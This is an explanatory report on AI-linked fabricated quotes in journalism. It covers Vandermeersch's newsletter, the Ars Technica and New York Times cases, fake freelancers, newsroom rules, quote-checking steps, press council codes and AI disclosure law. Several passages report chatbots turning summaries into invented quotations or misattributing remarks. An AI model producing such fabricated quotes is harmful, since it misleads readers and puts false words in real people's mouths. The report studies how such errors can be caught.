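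Like Vandermeersch, Edwards wrote about AI for a living. Ars Technica reviewed its recent work and found no other problems, but Edwards still lost his job. Mediahuis announced a temporary suspension for Vandermeersch after 15 affected posts and a delay of months. This contrast supports GeenStijl's complaint about leniency better than the blog's own example, a correspondent who had reportedly made up stories. Still, one dismissal at an American company doesn't establish what a Belgian company should have done.

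On 14 April, The New York Times published a false quote in which the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article was by the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff. The editor's note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes the remark as an AI summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". The tool added the quotation marks, which is one of the two possible explanations for Vandermeersch's quotes.

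A reader questioned the quote on social media the next day, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, which Unpublished reposted from the Canadian magazine The Walrus. The commentary *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the Times did not correct the quote until 1 May. The Times also reminded its freelancers of its AI rules, CJR reports, although a bureau chief had made the mistake.

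Writing in CJR a week after NRC's article, Emily Bell compared the case with a new book by Matt Goodwin, a right-wing British commentator, which appeared to be full of invented facts and quotes. Some of its citations had "ChatGPT" in the web address, which suggests that someone found the links through ChatGPT but doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the quotes.

### Invented authors, copied text and undeclared help

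Many other AI scandals in journalism had different causes. Most of the cases in *AI in journalism*, a running list for Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026), involve writers who were not who they claimed to be or freelancers who hid their use of AI. The table compares four of them with the cases at Ars Technica and The New York Times.

| Case | What was wrong | Who produced it | Missing check | Who noticed | What followed |
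|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Invented quotes from a real engineer | Senior AI reporter | Comparing the quotes with his actual words | The engineer | Retraction and dismissal |
| New York Times, Poilievre quote, April 2026 | AI summary presented as a politician's words | Canada bureau chief | Finding the words in a speech | A reader | Correction after 17 days |
| "Margaux Blanchard", August 2025 | Untraceable people in articles under an apparently false name | Unknown person posing as a freelancer | Confirming the author's identity and checking the facts | An editor who received a suspicious pitch | Wired, Business Insider and others removed articles |
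| Victoria Goldiee, November 2025 | Interviews that the supposed interviewees denied giving | Freelancer | Contacting the people quoted | An editor in Toronto who had accepted her pitch | Four publications removed articles |
| New York Times book review, March 2026 | Language and details from a Guardian review | Freelance reviewer | Comparing the draft with earlier reviews | A reader | Editor's note; the paper stopped working with him |
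| Crikey, March 2026 | Undeclared use of ChatGPT, against the site's rules | Outside contributor | Telling the contributor the rules | An AI professor | Crikey removed four articles |

These faults need different checks. Confirming a writer's identity can expose an invented author. Wired became suspicious of Blanchard because of an unusual payment request, and later admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked. An identity check would not have caught Vandermeersch, because the editors in Ireland knew who he was.

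Searching for a quote in its source would not have exposed the copying in the book review, because the copied words had no quotation marks to prompt a search. The reviewer, Alex Preston, said an AI tool had put the Guardian material into his draft and he had failed to remove it. Such a search would also miss an invented expert. In September 2026, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reported on a supposed psychology expert. A reporter can copy such an expert's emailed words exactly and still mislead readers, because the expert does not exist. Vandermeersch, by contrast, attributed false words to real people, who could deny them.

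In the Crikey case, the fault was the use of AI itself. The contributor, Jo Tarnawsky, said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrasing, but Toby Walsh, the professor who raised concerns, thought AI had written much of the article. Tobitt mentions no false quotes. The case is not equivalent to Vandermeersch's, because breaking a newsroom's rules is different from making a false statement about a real person.

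The summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times published in May 2025 has more in common with Vandermeersch's newsletter. A freelancer used AI to produce the list, which included books that do not exist, and the newspaper ran the supplement containing it without review by its editorial team. His newsletter apparently had no independent editor either.

His seniority makes the case more unusual. In ten of the twelve entries on Tobitt's list as it stood in April 2026, the suspect material came from outside the newsroom, through freelancers, contributors, suppliers or fake experts. Newsrooms have responded by becoming more suspicious of strangers. Kevin Edwards, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press who published a column by a fake author, said he would now have to treat new writers with suspicion. Suspicion of new writers doesn't help catch a false quote from a former editor-in-chief, whom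 colleagues have more reason to trust and may be less inclined to question.

### What Mediahuis's rules required

Mediahuis already had rules against each of Vandermeersch's mistakes. The Irish Times lists the relevant principles in its guidelines: verify that information is accurate and comes from a reputable source, make sure direct quotes are the words people said, and correct mistakes promptly and openly.

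Vandermeersch broke the rule on verification when he wrote from a chatbot's summary without checking it against the document. He broke the rule on quotes when he published words in quotation marks that he had not found in a source, whether he or the chatbot had added the marks. He later broke the rule on corrections when he realised some quotes were wrong and left them in place.

Mediahuis's chief executive called the company's AI rules strict, but earlier descriptions make them sound looser. In 2023 the group had a framework of seven principles, including transparency and human intervention. *How Mediahuis is easing generative AI into its newsrooms* (Majid, 2023) quotes the group's data director, Trui Lanckriet, calling this "more a direction than actually saying that 'you can't do this'". The Irish Independent's undated standards page, *Our Journalism*, also describes the framework as a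 starting point for discussions. Mediahuis may have tightened it since. Even without an AI policy, a journalist would know that quotes must be genuine.

Restricting which AI tools journalists may use would probably not have helped much. Mediahuis gives its Flemish staff a secured version of Microsoft Copilot, according to journalist.be's report on Flemish newsrooms. Its competitor DPG Media blocks ChatGPT for privacy and security reasons but allows NotebookLM, one of the tools Vandermeersch used. These restrictions mainly protect confidential material, and an approved chatbot can also get a quote wrong.

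A check by a second person would be a more useful addition. The Dutch journalists' union (NVJ) recommends this in its *Modelrichtlijn AI in de Journalistiek*, a model guideline for newsrooms. Under the guideline, a journalist starts the work, AI supports it and a journalist checks it, but someone other than the maker does the final check. AI output may never be the only basis for a published fact. Newsrooms may use AI to analyse documents if they verify the findings independently. These rules fit Vandermeersch's case closely, but the guideline is undated and may be newer than his posts, and a newsroom's own rules take precedence over it.

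Editors can miss false quotes, as happened with Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. It went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he later discovered 26 faulty quotes. Editors can improve the prose around a false quote without learning that it is false. The Irish newspapers that printed Vandermeersch's articles also had editors. A rule requiring a second reader would therefore work only if that reader opened the source of each quote, which is easier if the writer supplies a link and the relevant passage with the draft.

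### How to check one quote

For example, Vandermeersch attributed to Bell a line about journalism's next frontier being "immersive understanding", and credited it to CJR's special issue on journalism in 2050. A checker would start by opening the issue itself rather than another AI summary of it, which could repeat the error or introduce a new one.

The checker should then search for a short, distinctive phrase, such as "immersive understanding", because a different comma or an omitted word can prevent a whole sentence from matching. If the writer has translated the quote, the checker should search in the original language. Bell co-hosts the project's podcast, so the checker would also have to look for the passage in a transcript and confirm the words against the recording.

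If the words do appear, the checker should read the surrounding passages. Bell might have been quoting someone else, making a joke or describing a view she rejects. This step would catch the mistake recorded in the EBU study, where ChatGPT attributed to President Zelensky a remark that was in the article but came from a minister.

In this case the search would have found nothing, and the checker could have emailed Bell, who would presumably have disowned the words, as she later did to NRC. If she had confirmed the quote, she should also have been able to say where she said it. A speaker may like an invented line enough to approve it, but it still wouldn't have appeared in CJR, so the writer would have to present it as a new statement to the newsletter.

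If the speaker denies the quote or doesn't reply, the writer should cut the whole statement, not just the quotation marks.

This rightly puts the burden on the writer. Vandermeersch only needed to search the source he was citing, whereas Bell, once he had published, had to wonder about everything she had ever said in public. Checking before publication is quicker, but it still takes time. In journalist.be's report, the editor of a small professional magazine said that AI improved the quality of the work but saved little time, because staff had to compare so much with the source text.

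### What press councils require

Press councils deal mainly with what a publication does after an error, but their codes also set standards for reporting. Under the code of the Flemish press council, the Raad voor de Journalistiek (2023), journalists publish only information whose origin they know, check that it is true and do not put speed first. The code covers all forms of journalism in any medium, so its standards apply to newsletters as well as newspapers.

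The Flemish code is unusually clear that after a serious error online, the journalist must acknowledge the error and publish a correction, not just delete or update the article. By this standard, the removals at the Irish Independent would not have been enough on their own. Joshua King, editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, went further after finding apparently fabricated quotes in Goldiee's article. He removed it, told readers why and apologised directly to the people it quoted.

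Pieter Knapen, the Flemish council's former secretary general, told the European Federation of Journalists that the council was also the first in Europe to add a guideline on AI to its code. The English version on presscouncils.eu, *Guideline for article 12 on journalism and artificial intelligence* (2024), states that the editor-in-chief remains responsible for everything a newsroom publishes, however it was produced. This rule adds little protection in a newsletter whose writer is also its editor.

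In Ireland, the Press Ombudsman decides complaints that a member publication has broken the code of practice (Press Council of Ireland, 2026). People whom Vandermeersch misquoted in the Irish Independent could therefore complain, but only after publication and only if they discovered the quote. The system doesn't cover a self-published newsletter unless it belongs to a member publication. The Belfast Telegraph, in the United Kingdom, ran some of his work. Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, writes that the UK press regulator IPSO applies its code to all the content it regulates, whatever tools a journalist used.

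### Would disclosure have helped?

Disclosure means telling readers that AI was used in a piece, and for what. A newsroom that bans AI shouldn't need to disclose anything. If Vandermeersch had obeyed a ban like Crikey's, the chatbot summaries would never have reached his articles. But he was already breaking Mediahuis's rules, and a ban is hard to enforce because nobody watches a writer do research. AI detectors offer limited help because they "aren't very reliable", as Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press put it. Crikey also admitted that it hadn't sent Tarnawsky its guidelines.

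Narrower bans could have missed the problem. The Flemish investigative site Apache forbids using AI to produce or distribute journalism but lets reporters use it for research, such as translating or searching documents. Vandermeersch says his trouble began with summaries of reports, which is a research task. Under a rule like Apache's, a false quote could still enter an article through a reporter's notes.

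A publication can also label an article instead of removing it. When Tarnawsky's use of ChatGPT came to light, The Saturday Paper, another Australian publication, kept an article of hers online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus. Its publisher doesn't allow AI in producing journalism either, but readers could still judge the article for themselves.

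Newsrooms differ on how much AI use should require a label. The NVJ recommends telling readers whenever AI has played a role and suggests explaining how and why. In a CJR collection of advice from newsroom leaders, one policy requires a label only for "significant" use. A writer who regards an AI summary as background reading might not consider that use significant, even if half the quotes come from the summary.

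An AI label on Vandermeersch's posts would have given readers a reason for caution, but it would not have told them which quotes to doubt. It also would not have helped Bell, whose name would still have been attached to words she never said. In 2023, after errors came to light in CNET's AI-written finance articles, the technology site made its AI disclosure clearer, but it also had to correct 41 of the 77 articles because a clearer label would not have fixed the mistakes.

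OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an incident database entry about the dangers of unchecked AI text, is itself labelled "AI generated". According to the entry, the false quotes came from ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The label is a reason to treat that detail with caution, and readers would need another source to confirm it.

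More informative labels might change what writers do. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, recommends that a disclosure explain how a person verified the content. To complete such a statement honestly, Vandermeersch would have had to check his quotes or admit that he hadn't. The disclosure would still depend on his honesty, and writers have a reason to hide AI use. Research cited in journalist.be's report found that most news consumers distrust AI-generated news, so a careful writer who discloses AI use may lose trust that a careless writer keeps by hiding it.

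EU law would probably not have required a label on his articles. Article 50 of the AI Act requires organisations and professionals to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, months after his posts appeared. It also exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

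The Brussels college Erasmushogeschool, which refers to the provision by its old number, 52, took the exception to mean that no disclosure is necessary as long as a human is involved somewhere. The adopted text is stricter, requiring review or control as well as responsibility. But Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a newspaper could rely on the exception even if an editor had read an article without checking its quotes. Someone who writes a newsletter alone might also be able to rely on it by reviewing the text and taking responsibility for it themselves.
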